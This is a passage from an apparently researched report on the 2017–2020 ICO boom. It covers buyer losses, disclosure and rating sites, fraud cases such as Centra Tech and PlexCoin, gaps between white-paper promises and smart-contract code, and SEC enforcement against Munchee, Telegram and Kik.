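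Much of the later buyer's loss came from the general fall in cryptocurrency prices. Ether fell from about $1,400 in mid-January 2018 to about $133 at the end of the year. A token bought for 0.001 ether in mid-January cost $1.40. If it kept its value in ether, it was worth 13 cents by the end of December. If it lost half its value in ether, it was worth less than 7 cents, a loss of 95%.

In 2017 the same link had helped buyers. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli found positive average returns nine months after the ICO, but most of the gain came from the rise in ether. Buyers could have had that part of the gain by holding their ether instead of buying tokens.

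### How many projects survived

Benedetti and Kostovetsky used Twitter activity to estimate how many projects were still alive. They assumed a project had died if its official account posted nothing in the fifth month after the sale. By this test, 44.2% of the projects survived.

The figure is less alarming than it looks because 694 of the 1,554 ICOs behind it had neither reported raising money nor reached an exchange. More than half of those 694 had never opened a Twitter account, and most probably never got beyond an announcement. The survival rate was 83% among projects with a listed token and 48% among those that had raised money but had not listed. Benedetti and Kostovetsky estimate that projects that fell silent had taken only 11% of all the money invested.

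But posting on Twitter is a weak test, because an account can stay active for years without any working software behind it. Five months was also too short for most teams to deliver what they had promised. A better test is whether the business grew. Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, studied more than 1,500 ICOs that together raised $12.9 billion, and looked at whether the issuers hired more people and stayed in business. Those that did tended to disclose more, show a credible commitment to the project and have other signs of quality. Howell, Niessner and Yermack also found that listing a token on an exchange led to more hiring later.

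Lyandres and colleagues measured a team's commitment by the share of its tokens that it kept, because a team that sells nearly all of them has less reason to work once it has the money. On average, ICOs offered 56% of their tokens to the public. When a project offered 24 percentage points more than that, growth in its published code over the next year was about 8 points lower, and the number of people holding its token grew more slowly.

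### Whether buyers rewarded disclosure

Buyers rewarded disclosure to some extent during the boom, even without a rule requiring it. De Jong, Roosenboom and van der Kolk (2018) studied 630 ICOs up to the end of 2017 in *What determines success in initial coin offerings*. Projects that disclosed more were more successful at raising money and performed better afterward. Lyandres and colleagues found that projects with a white paper were 5 percentage points more likely to raise any money, and those that checked buyers' identities were 15 percentage points more likely.

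These results are fragile. When Lyandres and colleagues repeated their analysis of the sums raised, using one tracker's data at a time, the benefit of having a white paper disappeared for three of the four trackers. Earlier studies that relied on a single tracker may therefore have found false patterns or missed real ones. Moro, Gartner and Belghitar cite a study that found no significant link between having a white paper and reaching the minimum sum. Even a solid correlation would not show that disclosure brought in the money, because a competent team is likely to have both a better white paper and a better project.

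Bourveau, de George and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Disclosure and Information Intermediaries in an Unregulated Capital Market*, examined 2,113 ICOs and found large differences in how much issuers put in their white papers and whether they released their source code. They report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that ICOs with more disclosure were more likely to raise money when insiders had their own stake in the project and some arrangement tied their interests to the buyers'. This was sensible of buyers, since anybody can write a long white paper, and it deserves more weight when the writer stands to lose something if it turns out to be wrong.

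Buyers were much worse at telling honest projects from dishonest ones. Hu, Leone and Zhang, in *Credible Disclosure Signals in Unregulated Markets*, compared white papers on qualities that matter in company filings, such as how specific, original and readable they were. Only the amount of text about the project itself, as opposed to blockchains in general, predicted a lower risk of fraud, and investors did not fully distinguish the legitimate projects from the frauds. Lyandres and colleagues found that white papers with a higher share of technical words raised more money. They treat technical words as a sign that a paper is informative, but a founder without a real project can easily add them too.

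White papers could also change after people had paid. Before its ICO, the Aditus project wrote that it was selling 45% of its tokens. A later version of the paper gave the figure as 25%, and the version that was current when Lyandres and colleagues checked left it out. They found that at least 37% of the papers on project websites were labelled as revisions or updates. The SEC keeps the filings of companies that register shares, but ICO buyers often had no reliable record of what the issuer had promised.

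### Whether rating sites could stand in for a regulator

Private rating sites appeared to help buyers choose. According to London Business School, ICObench asked outside cryptocurrency experts for their views and ran an automatic system, "benchy", that combined several features of an offering, while other sites relied on their own analysts.

There is some evidence that the ratings were useful. Sites gave higher marks to projects that disclosed more, which gave issuers a reason to disclose more. De Jong and colleagues found that ICOs with high expert ratings at the time of the sale raised more and did better afterwards, and Bourveau and colleagues concluded in 2018 that rating providers could help investors judge quality. But Boreiko and Vidusso (2018), in *New blockchain intermediaries*, cite research in which the usual measures of a successful ICO were correlated with one another but not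 with the token's later performance. If that is right, a site could predict well which projects would raise money and still be of little help to buyers.

The sites also had little information to work with. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) compares the volunteer experts' reviews to those on crowdfunding platforms and financial chat websites. Issuers followed no accounting rules, so reviewers had no audited figures to check. Benedetti and Kostovetsky compared a sample of tracker entries with the companies' own announcements and found that ICObench and ICOrating often had basic facts wrong. Sites that could not reliably report the terms of a sale probably did not test the software.

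Rating sites therefore did part of a regulator's job. They gathered scattered information and gave issuers a reason to publish more of it. But they could not demand documents or freeze money, and an issuer who lied to them risked little more than a bad review. Volunteer reviewers did not face the liability that pushes underwriters and auditors to check a share offering, and a detailed white paper could earn a good rating even if its claims were false.

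## False claims about blockchain technology and the fraud cases, 2017 to 2021

Some promoters made up the product, staff or business partners in their white papers. Some real teams described buyer protections that their smart contracts did not contain, and others predicted a product they never built. The antifraud rules plainly cover made-up facts but rarely reach an honest forecast. Claims about missing protections fall between the two. A regulator therefore needed different evidence for each kind of claim.

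### Invented products, staff and partners

On 29 September 2017 the SEC (2017) sued Maksim Zaslavskiy, a Brooklyn businessman, and two companies that sold tokens called REcoin and Diamond. Zaslavskiy advertised REcoin as the first cryptocurrency backed by real estate and Diamond as a club backed by diamonds, but he had bought neither property nor diamonds. He promised that a team of lawyers, brokers and accountants would invest the money, but he had not hired or consulted any. He told buyers that REcoin had raised between $2 million and $4 million, but it had raised about $300,000. According to the SEC, the tokens did not exist either.

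The SEC could show this without examining any software. Zaslavskiy pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit securities fraud, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in November 2019. The prosecutor, Richard Donoghue, called the scheme "an old-fashioned fraud camouflaged as cutting-edge technology" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Brooklyn Businessman Sentenced to 18 Months’ Imprisonment for Defrauding Investors*, 2019).

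PlexCoin, which Dominic Lacroix sold from Quebec, was a similar case. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2017), Lacroix promised early buyers a return of 1,354% within 29 days. The SEC treated this forecast as false because he had no reasonable basis for it. PlexCoin's promoters also claimed to have a team of about forty specialists around the world, whose names they said they kept secret so that rivals could not recruit them. The SEC found only a handful of Lacroix's employees in Quebec. It believed the secrecy was meant to hide Lacroix himself, who had pleaded guilty in 2013 to making false statements in an earlier investment scheme.

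The SEC tied Lacroix to the sale through ordinary records. He had registered the websites and paid for them in his own name. Someone had logged in to the project's Facebook pages from an internet address that his companies used, and a credit card in his name was linked to the pages.

In July 2017 a Quebec tribunal ordered Lacroix not to sell PlexCoin, but the presale opened on 7 August anyway. A Facebook page connected to the project later offered a T-shirt showing a man making a rude gesture at the Quebec regulator's logo. The order had little effect because Lacroix could still collect money worldwide through online payment accounts and blockchain addresses. A US court froze his assets in December, but in June 2018 the SEC returned to court because he had been spending buyers' money from secret accounts, including one in his brother's name.

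Lacroix and his partner settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Defendants Charged in Fraudulent ICO to Pay Nearly $7 Million* (2019) lists about $4.8 million of investors' money that the authorities had secured, most of it through a receiver in Quebec. The SEC had also accused the promoters of misstating the $15 million that PlexCoin had supposedly raised, and the court put their gains at about $4.6 million. If the court's figure is right, buyers stood to recover most of their money.

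### Centra Tech

Centra Tech made more elaborate false claims. Sohrab Sharma, Robert Farkas and Raymond Trapani sold tokens from 30 July to 5 October 2017 to fund a debit card that would let people spend cryptocurrency at any shop that took Visa or Mastercard. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2018), they raised at least $32 million from thousands of buyers. Their white paper displayed the logos of Visa, Mastercard and a bank called The Bancorp under the heading "Centra Tech Partners", but none of the three had any agreement with Centra. The white paper dated the supposed Visa licence to January 2017, six months before Sharma incorporated the company.

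The founders also invented a chief executive, "Michael Edwards", with a Harvard business degree and more than 20 years in banking. They used photographs from the internet and pictures of other people for their fictional executives.

Centra's supposed partners knew about the lie early and could easily have exposed it. The Bancorp ordered Centra to stop using its name on 30 August, during the presale, and Visa did the same on 10 October. But they sent these orders in private letters, so most buyers had no way of learning about them until the New York Times questioned the partnerships on 27 October, three weeks after the sale had ended. Courthouse News reported that a buyer named Rensel, who had invested $3,250.75, sued after learning the truth from the Times article.

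Text messages between Centra's founders proved that they knew their claims were false. When the SEC announced the REcoin case, Sharma told his two co-founders to remove from the website everything that Centra "can't offer today", including the claim that cards had already shipped. After The Bancorp's letter, he proposed to "blame freelancers". He sent a forged contract with the bank to an investment company, which put in about 40,000 ether, then worth about $14 million. Trapani told a buyer that he used the Centra card and app for everything, although neither existed.

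The REcoin case had frightened the founders into hiding evidence, but they went on selling tokens for another six days.

The founders also interfered with the online reviews and market price that a buyer who distrusted the white paper might have checked. They paid one critic 2,000 tokens, worth about $2,000, to take down a video. "To us its air," Sharma wrote. In late August they spent about 250 ether, or $75,000, buying their own token, and Sharma estimated that this had raised the price by 30%.

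The FBI arrested all three in April 2018, and they all pleaded guilty. Sharma was sentenced to eight years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Leading Co-Founder Of Cryptocurrency Company Sentenced To 8 Years In Prison*). The government had seized 100,000 ether from the scheme and sold it for $33.4 million, which it planned to use to compensate victims. Prosecutors valued the victims' payments at just over $25 million as of October 2017, so victims had a fair chance of being fully repaid in dollars. The SEC (2022) obtained final judgments against the three founders in May 2022, and the court treated the sums they owed as already covered by the criminal forfeitures.

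### Undisclosed payments to celebrities

Centra also paid celebrities to advertise the sale. The boxer Floyd Mayweather told his Twitter followers to "Get yours before they sell out, I got mine" without disclosing that Centra had paid him $100,000. Trapani told a Fortune reporter that two celebrity promoters had become managing partners of the company, and the magazine printed the claim.

In November 2018 Mayweather and the music producer DJ Khaled settled with the SEC. Under the Securities Act, anyone paid to promote a security has to disclose the payment and the amount, even if the rest of the advertisement is true. Mayweather had received another $200,000 from two other issuers, and Khaled had received $50,000 from Centra. Including penalties and interest, Mayweather paid $614,775 and Khaled $152,725, and both agreed to stop promoting securities for a time.

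The SEC needed much less evidence against the celebrities than against Centra's founders. A public post and a record of the payment were enough, and the SEC did not have to prove that the celebrities knew the card was fake.

### Protections missing from the code

REcoin, PlexCoin and Centra are extreme cases. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined the more respectable end of the market, using the 50 ICOs that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total. It compared what each project promised buyers in its white paper, sale agreements and other marketing material with its smart contracts, to see whether the code enforced the promises.

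They looked for a cap on the number of tokens, since an issuer who can create more at will can dilute everybody else. They also looked for vesting, where founders receive their tokens gradually and so have a reason to stay. Some projects promised to "burn", or permanently destroy, some of their tokens. All three can be written into a smart contract. For vesting, for example, the contract holds the founders' tokens until a set date.

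The researchers could read the code of 45 of the 50 projects. One of the other five had released no code, and the rest had published it only in machine language or behind other contracts.

| Promise | Projects that made it | Projects whose code enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of tokens | 40 | 29 |
| Burning of tokens | 19 | 12 |
| Vesting for insiders | 36 | 11 |

Vesting promises were the least likely to appear in the code, and 25 of the 36 were missing. Kin, a token from the messaging company Kik, partly kept its promise. Its code released Kik's 30% stake on the schedule in the white paper. The white paper also gave a detailed schedule for another 60%, which belonged to a foundation, but the researchers found no code for that schedule. Whoever held the private keys to one contract controlled those tokens.

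Cohney and colleagues also checked whether issuers could change a token after selling it. Code on a blockchain is supposed to be permanent, but a token's main contract can store the address of a second contract and run whatever code it finds there. If the issuer replaces the address, the token follows new rules even though the main contract's code is the same. Twelve of the 50 projects had kept some power to change their tokens, and only four of the twelve had told buyers. Polybius, which planned a digital bank, had mentioned an extra contract that would let holders approve changes by a two-thirds vote. Its code let the team propose any new contract and, after three days, put it into effect for every holder who had not opted out.

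Of the 49 projects that the researchers could score, 14 (29%) had no mismatch between promises and code, 19 had one and 16 had more. The 29% overstates how many projects protected their buyers, because a project that made no promises could not have a mismatch, and nine of the 45 had not promised vesting at all. The sample is also not typical of 2017, since it contains only the biggest sales. The researchers read the code as a skilled investor with limited time would, and they accept that they may have missed something.

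Founders can keep a promise to hold their tokens even if the code doesn't enforce it, because a written contract requires it or because they want to. But buyers in that position were relying on the founders' word, and the code was supposed to make that unnecessary. An undisclosed power to rewrite the token is more serious, and it looks like the kind of omission that the antifraud rules cover.

Buyers do not seem to have noticed when a project's code failed to enforce its promises. For the study, the law professor Robert Bartlett compared the prices of the 50 tokens and found that projects that promised vesting had higher returns, but whether the code enforced the promise made no consistent difference. Anybody could have checked the code free of charge, but apparently hardly anybody did. Of the five most popular English-language rating sites, only one mentioned smart contracts in its method,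 and it rarely if ever analysed any.

### Forecasts that failed

By January 2019, a year or more after raising their money, 11 of the 50 projects had not released even a demo. Each had raised more than $20 million, for a total of at least $220 million. Polybius did release a product, but it was not the bank described in its white paper. The team blamed a European Union regulation that had come out years before the sale.

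This is weak evidence of dishonesty. Ethereum's network also arrived late, and software projects with much more experienced managers often miss their dates. Polybius's explanation is suspicious, since a team planning a bank might be expected to know banking rules, but it is also consistent with incompetence.

Centra's marketing mixed forecasts with factual claims. The company predicted an online superstore where people would shop with cryptocurrency, described its exchange as being in the "final stages" of launch, and claimed that its cards had shipped. Only the claim about the cards was a simple statement about the present, and the SEC could disprove it without asking what anyone had intended. The claim about the exchange is harder to disprove, because a team that has written a few pages of code may sincerely believe it is nearly finished, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is without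 seeing the work.

### Companies that added blockchain to their business

Some publicly traded companies joined the boom by announcing a move into blockchain technology. Long Island Iced Tea, a small soft-drink maker, renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. Its share price soared, although the company's plans were never very clear, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Delists the Iced Tea Company That Added Blockchain to Its Name* (2021). Mondaq's *SEC Scrutinizes Pumping of Blockchain Related Securities* noted similar jumps in the share prices of a cigar maker and a sports-bra company.

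Long Blockchain had told investors in a press release that there was "no assurance" it would succeed in developing the technology or making money from it. The disclosure system calls for such warnings, and investors bought the shares anyway. The warning also made a fraud case difficult. The name change was real, and the company had not claimed to have a product.

Nasdaq moved to delist Long Blockchain's shares in February 2018 because it believed the company had made statements designed to mislead investors and exploit the interest in bitcoin. The SEC revoked the registration of the shares three years later because, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto-Craze Icon Long Blockchain Has Shares Delisted by SEC* (2021), the company had filed no financial reports for any period after September 2018. The SEC noted that the company's move into blockchain technology had never materialised.

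In July 2021 the SEC also brought an insider-trading case. It alleged that Eric Watson, a Long Blockchain insider, had disclosed the plan before it was announced, and that the news reached the investor Gannon Giguiere, who bought 35,000 shares within hours. Giguiere sold them within two hours of the press release for a profit of more than $160,000. Almost seven years after the trades, the SEC (2024) obtained a judgment and a $75,000 penalty against the man who had passed on the tip. Neither of the SEC's cases charged the company with lying about blockchain.

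The SEC could act much faster by suspending trading. It can halt trading in a share for up to ten trading days if it thinks investors need protection. Doubts about the accuracy of public information are enough, and the SEC does not have to prove that anyone lied. Winston & Strawn's *Crypto Developments 2018* (2019) counts seven suspensions connected to crypto-assets in 2017 and nine in 2018, compared with none in 2015 or 2016.

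In February 2018 the SEC (2018) suspended three companies together, Cherubim Interests, PDX Partners and Victura Construction Group. All had announced in January that they had acquired "AAA-rated assets" from a subsidiary of a cryptocurrency investor, and the SEC took about six weeks to act. In October it suspended American Retail Group, which had described its token sale as officially registered with the SEC, a claim that was unusually easy for the agency to check. Other claims were vaguer, such as UBI Blockchain Internet's plan to trace food and drugs to their source. One suspension concerned inconsistent descriptions of two Swedish-listed products that tracked bitcoin and ether, rather than a company's claims about its business.

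Most of these shares traded outside the main exchanges, where trading often never properly recovers from a ten-day suspension. Brokers may not recommend a suspended share again until the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers, has approved new paperwork, and few want to vouch for a company that the SEC has just questioned. The suspension stops new buyers from being misled, but existing shareholders can no longer easily sell. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce complained in 2018 that small investors probably did not understand that "ten days" meant "indefinitely". Her criticism is fair, though a slower procedure would have left more people buying at inflated prices.

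Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) studied this behaviour across the market in *Riding the Blockchain Mania*. They collected the first 8-K filings (reports of important events) in which listed companies mentioned blockchain technology or bitcoin. The number rose sharply in the last quarter of 2017, along with the price of bitcoin. Many of the filings were speculative and only vaguely mentioned something the company might do. Share prices jumped after these filings, more so when bitcoin had been rising, and the gains reversed over the following month. Some of the companies may have been sincere, but investors had little to go on besides the word "blockchain". Unlike ICO issuers, these companies were already filing reports with the SEC, but this did not prevent the overreaction.

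### How common fraud was

The most widely quoted estimate, that about 80% of ICOs were scams, comes from *Cryptoasset Market Coverage Initiation* (2018) by Satis Group, a firm that advised on token sales. Satis sorted the ICOs of 2017 by outcome and classified 78% as scams, 4% as failed and 3% as dead. The other 15% had reached an exchange. But the scams had taken only 11% of the money raised, or $1.34 billion of $11.9 billion.

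Both figures can be true because scams were mostly small. Suppose 80 sham offerings collect $10,000 each and 20 genuine ones collect $5 million each. The shams are 80% of the offerings but take less than 1% of the money. The share by number estimates the chance that an ICO picked at random is a scam. The share by money is a better measure of the damage, and it suggests that buyers put most of their money into projects that people at least tried to build.

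Satis defined scams broadly, counting any project that had invited investment with no intention of doing the work, and also any that online communities had judged to be a scam. An offering could therefore count without having raised any money. The judgments of online communities are also unreliable. Satis's list of the three largest scams included Savedroid, a German company whose founder had pretended to run off with the money as a publicity stunt and reappeared a day later.

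The money figure also has a large error. The three largest scams account for $1.31 billion of the $1.34 billion, and $600 million of that is what one of them, a Texas venture called AriseBank, claimed to have raised. Federal prosecutors later charged its chief executive with taking about $4 million. Without the $600 million, the scams' share drops from 11% to less than 7%. Zaslavskiy also exaggerated REcoin's takings at least sixfold, so any estimate that relies on what fraudsters said they raised is likely to be too high.

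Other estimates measure different things. Cohney and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal review from May 2018 that found warning signs in about 20% of ICOs, such as copied white papers, promised returns and fake founder profiles. These signs justify suspicion but don't prove fraud, and a careful fraudster would avoid them. They also cite a Reuters report on an Ernst & Young study, which found that more than 10% of $3.7 billion raised in ICOs had been stolen. Hackers took much of that money, from both honest and dishonest projects.

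The number of official cases is far lower, since regulators pursued only some of the suspects. By August 2018, state and provincial regulators in North America had about 200 active investigations into ICOs and other crypto-assets and had brought 46 enforcement actions. More than 1,100 ICOs had raised money since the start of 2017, by the count Cohney and colleagues use.

*Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud* (Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher, 2022) covered attacks by outsiders as well as misconduct by issuers, and found that ICOs involving fraud were on average much larger than the rest. Satis appeared to find the opposite, but its study counted different things and included many offerings that hardly anybody had paid into. Hackers, and phishers who trick people into sending money to the wrong address, have good reason to target a sale that is collecting millions. Large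 frauds are also more likely to leave complaints and news reports for researchers to find.

Under this definition, an honest team's project can count as a fraud case because someone else robbed its buyers. Phishers and hackers were more likely to target projects that had published their code, so the openness that Cohney and colleagues looked for had a drawback. Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher found it extremely difficult to predict fraud from what buyers could know at the time of the sale. They concluded that someone other than the issuer, such as a specialised platform or a venture capital fund, should check projects before the public buys.

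## SEC action against unregistered sales, 2017 to 2020

Regulators could not prove that many issuers had lied, but the SEC could still charge them with selling unregistered securities, which requires no proof of intent. It brought its first ICO case on this charge alone in December 2017. Over the next three years, it used the same charge against small start-ups, the company behind the largest ICO ever held, and two messaging companies that contested it in court.

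### Munchee and the utility token

Munchee, a small San Francisco company, ran an iPhone app where people posted photographs and reviews of restaurant meals. In October 2017 it announced that it would sell 225 million MUN tokens to raise about $15 million for improving the app. Users would earn tokens by writing reviews, restaurants would spend them on advertising, and diners would eventually pay for meals with them. Nobody could buy anything with the tokens yet, but unlike The DAO, Munchee had a real product and a plausible use for its token. Its sale therefore tested the utility token argument, which the SEC's July 2017 report had not addressed.

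The SEC judged the token by how Munchee sold it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Munchee Inc* (2017), the company wrote "199% GAINS on MUN token at ICO price!" on Facebook and linked to a video whose presenter speculated that $1,000 could become $94,000. Munchee promised that the token would trade on at least one US exchange within 30 days of the sale, long before anyone could spend it, and said it might destroy some tokens to raise the value of the rest. It advertised on forums for cryptocurrency investors, not to restaurant owners or its own users. Its promoters also translated the sale documents to reach buyers in South Korea and Russia. The translations are the most telling detail because the app was available only in the United States, so these buyers probably did not want the token for reviewing restaurants.

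The SEC added that a token can be a security even if it has a practical use on the day of sale. It left some room for a true utility token by citing a 1975 Supreme Court case, which held that people who bought "stock" in a housing cooperative only to get a flat were not buying a security. By that logic, a company that sold tokens only to its own customers and never mentioned resale might have stayed outside securities law, though few ICOs were sold that way.

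Munchee told buyers in its white paper that it had done a "Howey analysis" and found no significant risk, but it did not publish the analysis. SEC staff contacted the company on 1 November 2017, the second day of the sale, and Munchee shut the sale down within hours. It had not delivered any tokens, and it returned about 200 ether, then worth $60,000, to about 40 buyers. The SEC imposed no penalty.

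### Paragon, Airfox and Gladius

The next registration cases came almost a year later, against issuers that had already taken investors' money. On 16 November 2018 the SEC (2018) announced settlements with Airfox and Paragon, which had both sold tokens between August and October 2017, after the DAO report. Airfox, a Boston start-up, had raised about $15 million for an app that would let people in emerging markets earn tokens by interacting with advertisements and exchange them for mobile data. Paragon had raised about $12 million to bring blockchain technology to the cannabis industry. Each company agreed to pay $250,000, and these were the SEC's first civil penalties solely for failing to register an ICO.

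The two companies also had to register their tokens, file regular reports for at least a year, and offer refunds. A buyer who still held tokens could return them for the purchase price plus interest, and one who had sold at a loss could claim damages. Steven Peikin, co-director of the SEC's enforcement division, called the orders "a model for companies" that had held ICOs and now wanted to comply.

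Lawyers at Latham & Watkins doubted that a token project could survive this treatment. *SEC Ends 2018 Signaling Its Approach to Regulating the Cryptocurrency Markets* (Sikora, Wink and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the fine might harm a project less than the trading restrictions. Once a token was treated as a security, American exchanges could list it only if they were registered or had an exemption, and the project's own network might have to register as an exchange or broker before users could pass tokens to one another. Under these restrictions, a token meant to be used like money would hardly circulate. The lawyers noted that, soon after the order, AirTokens no longer seemed to be available for trading.

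Carrier EQ's *Form 10-Q* (2020), a quarterly report filed under Airfox's legal name, puts the approved refund claims at $3.29 million including interest, about a fifth of the $15.4 million raised. By the end of December 2019, Airfox had paid every approved claimant who had returned their tokens. The filing does not explain why other buyers got nothing. Some had probably sold at a profit and had no loss to claim, and others may never have seen the notice. In June 2021 the company, by then part of the Brazilian retail group Via Varejo, dropped the token project. Carrier EQ's *Form 8-K* (2021) attributes the decision to the lack of any legal regime under which the tokens could move freely. The tokens lost all their functions, and the company planned to book about $12.5 million of the buyers' money as income.

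Paragon's buyers did much worse. Six weeks after the settlement, the company had $36,559 in cash and cryptocurrency valued at $54,106, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Paragon Coin Starts Processing SEC Mandated Refunds for Money Raised via ICO*. Paragon defaulted on the refunds and paid only $175,000 of the penalty. The SEC had sent that money to the US Treasury, assuming that Paragon would compensate buyers itself, and had to recall it and set up a fund. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Paragon Coin, Inc* (2022), the agency approved payments of $167,665 in December 2022, five years after the sale. This was about 1.4 cents for each dollar raised.

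Gladius, a Washington company that planned a market in spare internet bandwidth, raised $12.7 million in late 2017 and reported itself to the SEC in the summer of 2018. In February 2019 the SEC (2019) settled without a penalty, in return for the same promises of refunds and registration. Gladius was due to register by May 2019, but The Next Web (2019) reported that it got an extension to 18 November. The Block's *Months after SEC settlement, crypto startup Gladius shuts down* (2019) reported that within days of the new deadline, co-founder Alex Godwin announced that the company had run out of money and was closing at once.

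The fall in ether's price alone could have ruined Gladius. The nearly 24,000 ether it collected would have been worth about $3.2 million at the end of 2018, a quarter of its dollar value when buyers paid. *Get Right with the Authorities*, Forkast's guide for issuers considering a settlement, had raised the questions of what would happen to companies that could not afford refunds and whether buyers who had paid in cryptocurrency would get back dollars. The SEC's settlement model suited companies that still had most of the money they had raised, but by 2019 many no longer had it.

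The SEC continued to settle with issuers. In December 2019 Blockchain of Things agreed to pay a small fine and offer refunds, which The Block's *ICO issuer avoids chopping block* (2019) described as part of a pattern of letting honest issuers stay in business. In February 2020 the SEC settled with Enigma, which had raised about $45 million in 2017, for a $500,000 penalty, registration, and refunds for buyers who claimed them (SEC, 2020). Salt and Unikrn settled that September, according to Kutak Rock's *SEC Kicks Kik to the Curb* (2020).

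### Block.one

Block.one, the company behind EOS, got much gentler terms. It sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018, starting just before the DAO report and continuing for almost a year after it. On 30 September 2019, the SEC (2019) announced that the company would pay a $24 million penalty to settle. CoinDesk's *EOS Maker Block.One Settles With SEC Over Unregistered Securities Sale* (2019) put this at 0.58% of the $4.1 billion raised.

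The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2019) pointed out that the SEC had required refunds from smaller issuers but did not require them for American buyers in this case, and did not impose a penalty that was large relative to the sale. Nebulous, a Boston company that raised only $120,000 from a token sale in 2014, had to repay all of it with interest and pay a penalty of $80,000, equal to two thirds of what it had raised.

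The best defence of the Block.one settlement is that much of the money came from abroad. If Americans supplied a tenth of it, the penalty was about 6% of what they invested, a higher percentage than Airfox paid. But the SEC said only that "a portion" came from US investors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the penalty was proportionate.

### The SAFT and Telegram

Some lawyers thought a Simple Agreement for Future Tokens, or SAFT, was a legal way to sell a utility token before it worked. Under a SAFT, a buyer pays now for the right to receive tokens once the issuer launches its network. The issuer accepts that this right is a security and sells it only to accredited investors under an exemption, usually Rule 506(c). They argued that the token would be a working product by the time investors received it, so the investors could sell it to anybody without registration.

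The theory fails if buyers still depend on the issuer's work when they receive the tokens. The exemption is also a problem because it covers sales to people who buy for themselves. Securities law treats someone who buys from an issuer in order to resell to the public as an underwriter, and a sale through underwriters is a public offering.

Telegram, a messaging company founded by the brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov, used this design on a huge scale. In early 2018 it sold the right to 2.9 billion Grams, the currency of a planned blockchain called TON, to 175 wealthy individuals and institutions for $1.7 billion. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2020), in *SEC v. Telegram*, set out the terms:

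| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 81, including 34 in the US | 94, including 5 in the US |
| Money raised | $850 million | $850 million |
| Price per Gram | About $0.38 | About $1.33 |
| Limits on resale | Lifted in stages, 3 to 18 months after launch | None |

Telegram's pricing formula put the Gram at about $3.62 at launch. A first-round buyer who paid $380,000 for a million Grams could therefore expect to hold tokens worth $3.6 million.

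The SEC had contacted Telegram about the first round by 2 February 2018, and Telegram raised about half of its money after that, in a second round that ran from February to March. The SEC did not sue until October 2019, just before Telegram was due to deliver the Grams. Telegram agreed not to deliver them until the court had heard the case (Goodwin, *SEC Wins Injunctive Relief to Prevent Telegram's Distribution*, 2020).

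Telegram argued that only its agreements with the 175 buyers were securities, and that it had sold them under a valid exemption. It said the buyers' later resales of Grams would be separate transactions in a currency. Castel disagreed and blocked the distribution on 24 March 2020. He reasoned that nobody would pay $1.7 billion for a means of storing or transferring money. The buyers wanted to resell, and Telegram had designed the discounts and resale dates to make that profitable. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Telegram Court Halts Grams Delivery* (2020) quotes his description of the plan as a "disguised public offering".

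Telegram had also disclaimed any future role in the network, posting a notice in January 2020 that it would have no control over TON and that "Grams won't help you get rich". Castel gave more weight to what Telegram had told investors while raising money. It had promised to put a TON wallet inside its messaging app, which had about 300 million monthly users, and to make the Gram the main currency there. It had also described a foundation, with both Durovs on its board, that could buy Grams to support the price. He concluded that, as a matter of fact if not of contract, Telegram would be the network's guiding force while the first buyers sold their tokens to the public.

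This was a preliminary injunction, so the SEC only had to show that it was likely to win. Castel also wrote that a cryptocurrency run by a decentralised community, such as bitcoin, would probably not be a security. In his view, the security was the whole set of contracts and understandings around the Gram. Judges in later cases, including the SEC's suit against Ripple, disagreed about how far this reasoning applies.

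### Buyers outside the United States

Telegram then asked Castel to let it deliver Grams to buyers outside the United States. Americans had supplied $424.5 million, a quarter of the money, and both companies the SEC had sued were foreign. Telegram relied on *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that limited how far US securities law reaches abroad, according to Castel's order of 1 April in *SEC v. Telegram* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020).

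Castel refused, writing that Telegram had already had a full and fair chance to argue that the injunction was too broad. The request also conflicted with his reasoning on resale, since foreign buyers could sell their Grams to Americans over a blockchain designed for anyone to use under a pseudonym. Telegram abandoned TON in May 2020 and settled in June, agreeing to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

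The order gave an American court control over a launch for which foreigners had provided three quarters of the money. This was hard on foreign buyers who had no objection to the deal. But a narrower injunction would have been easy to get around, because a token is not tied to any country once it is on the blockchain. A country may have no practical way to protect its own public from a global token sale without stopping the sale for everyone.

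### Kik

Kik, a Canadian company with a popular but unprofitable messaging app, used a SAFT for only about half of its sale. Between June and 11 September 2017 it sold $50 million of future Kin tokens to 50 accredited investors at a 30% discount. The next day it opened a public sale, in which about 10,000 buyers paid ether worth $49.2 million. The SEC sued in June 2019. Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) ruled for the SEC on the undisputed facts, without a trial, in *SEC v. Kik Interactive* on 30 September.

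The evidence that Kik led buyers to expect profits was similar to the evidence in Munchee's case. Kik's chief executive toured several cities telling audiences that early buyers "could make a lot of money", because the supply of Kin was fixed and demand would grow. When Kik delivered the tokens, holders could not buy any goods or services with them. Kik offered only a digital wallet and some stickers.

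Kik's main argument against a common enterprise was that its terms of use ruled out any continuing duty to buyers. Hellerstein answered that a contract is not the only evidence of what a company has undertaken. Kik had put the proceeds in a single bank account and spent them on building the service it had promised, and the value of every token depended on whether that service succeeded. It did not matter that buyers could sell at different times, because the price at any moment still depended on the same project.

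The private sale was unlawful too. *SEC Versus Kik*, a commentary on the ruling, lists the factors for deciding whether two sales are one offering, including whether they belong to a single plan of financing, involve the same kind of security and take place at about the same time. Kik had planned both sales together to raise $100 million for one project, delivered identical tokens to both groups and left less than a day between the sales. The clearest difference was that the private buyers paid in dollars and the public in ether. The exemption for the private sale allowed only accredited investors, so it did not apply once Hellerstein counted the 10,000 public buyers as part of the same offering.

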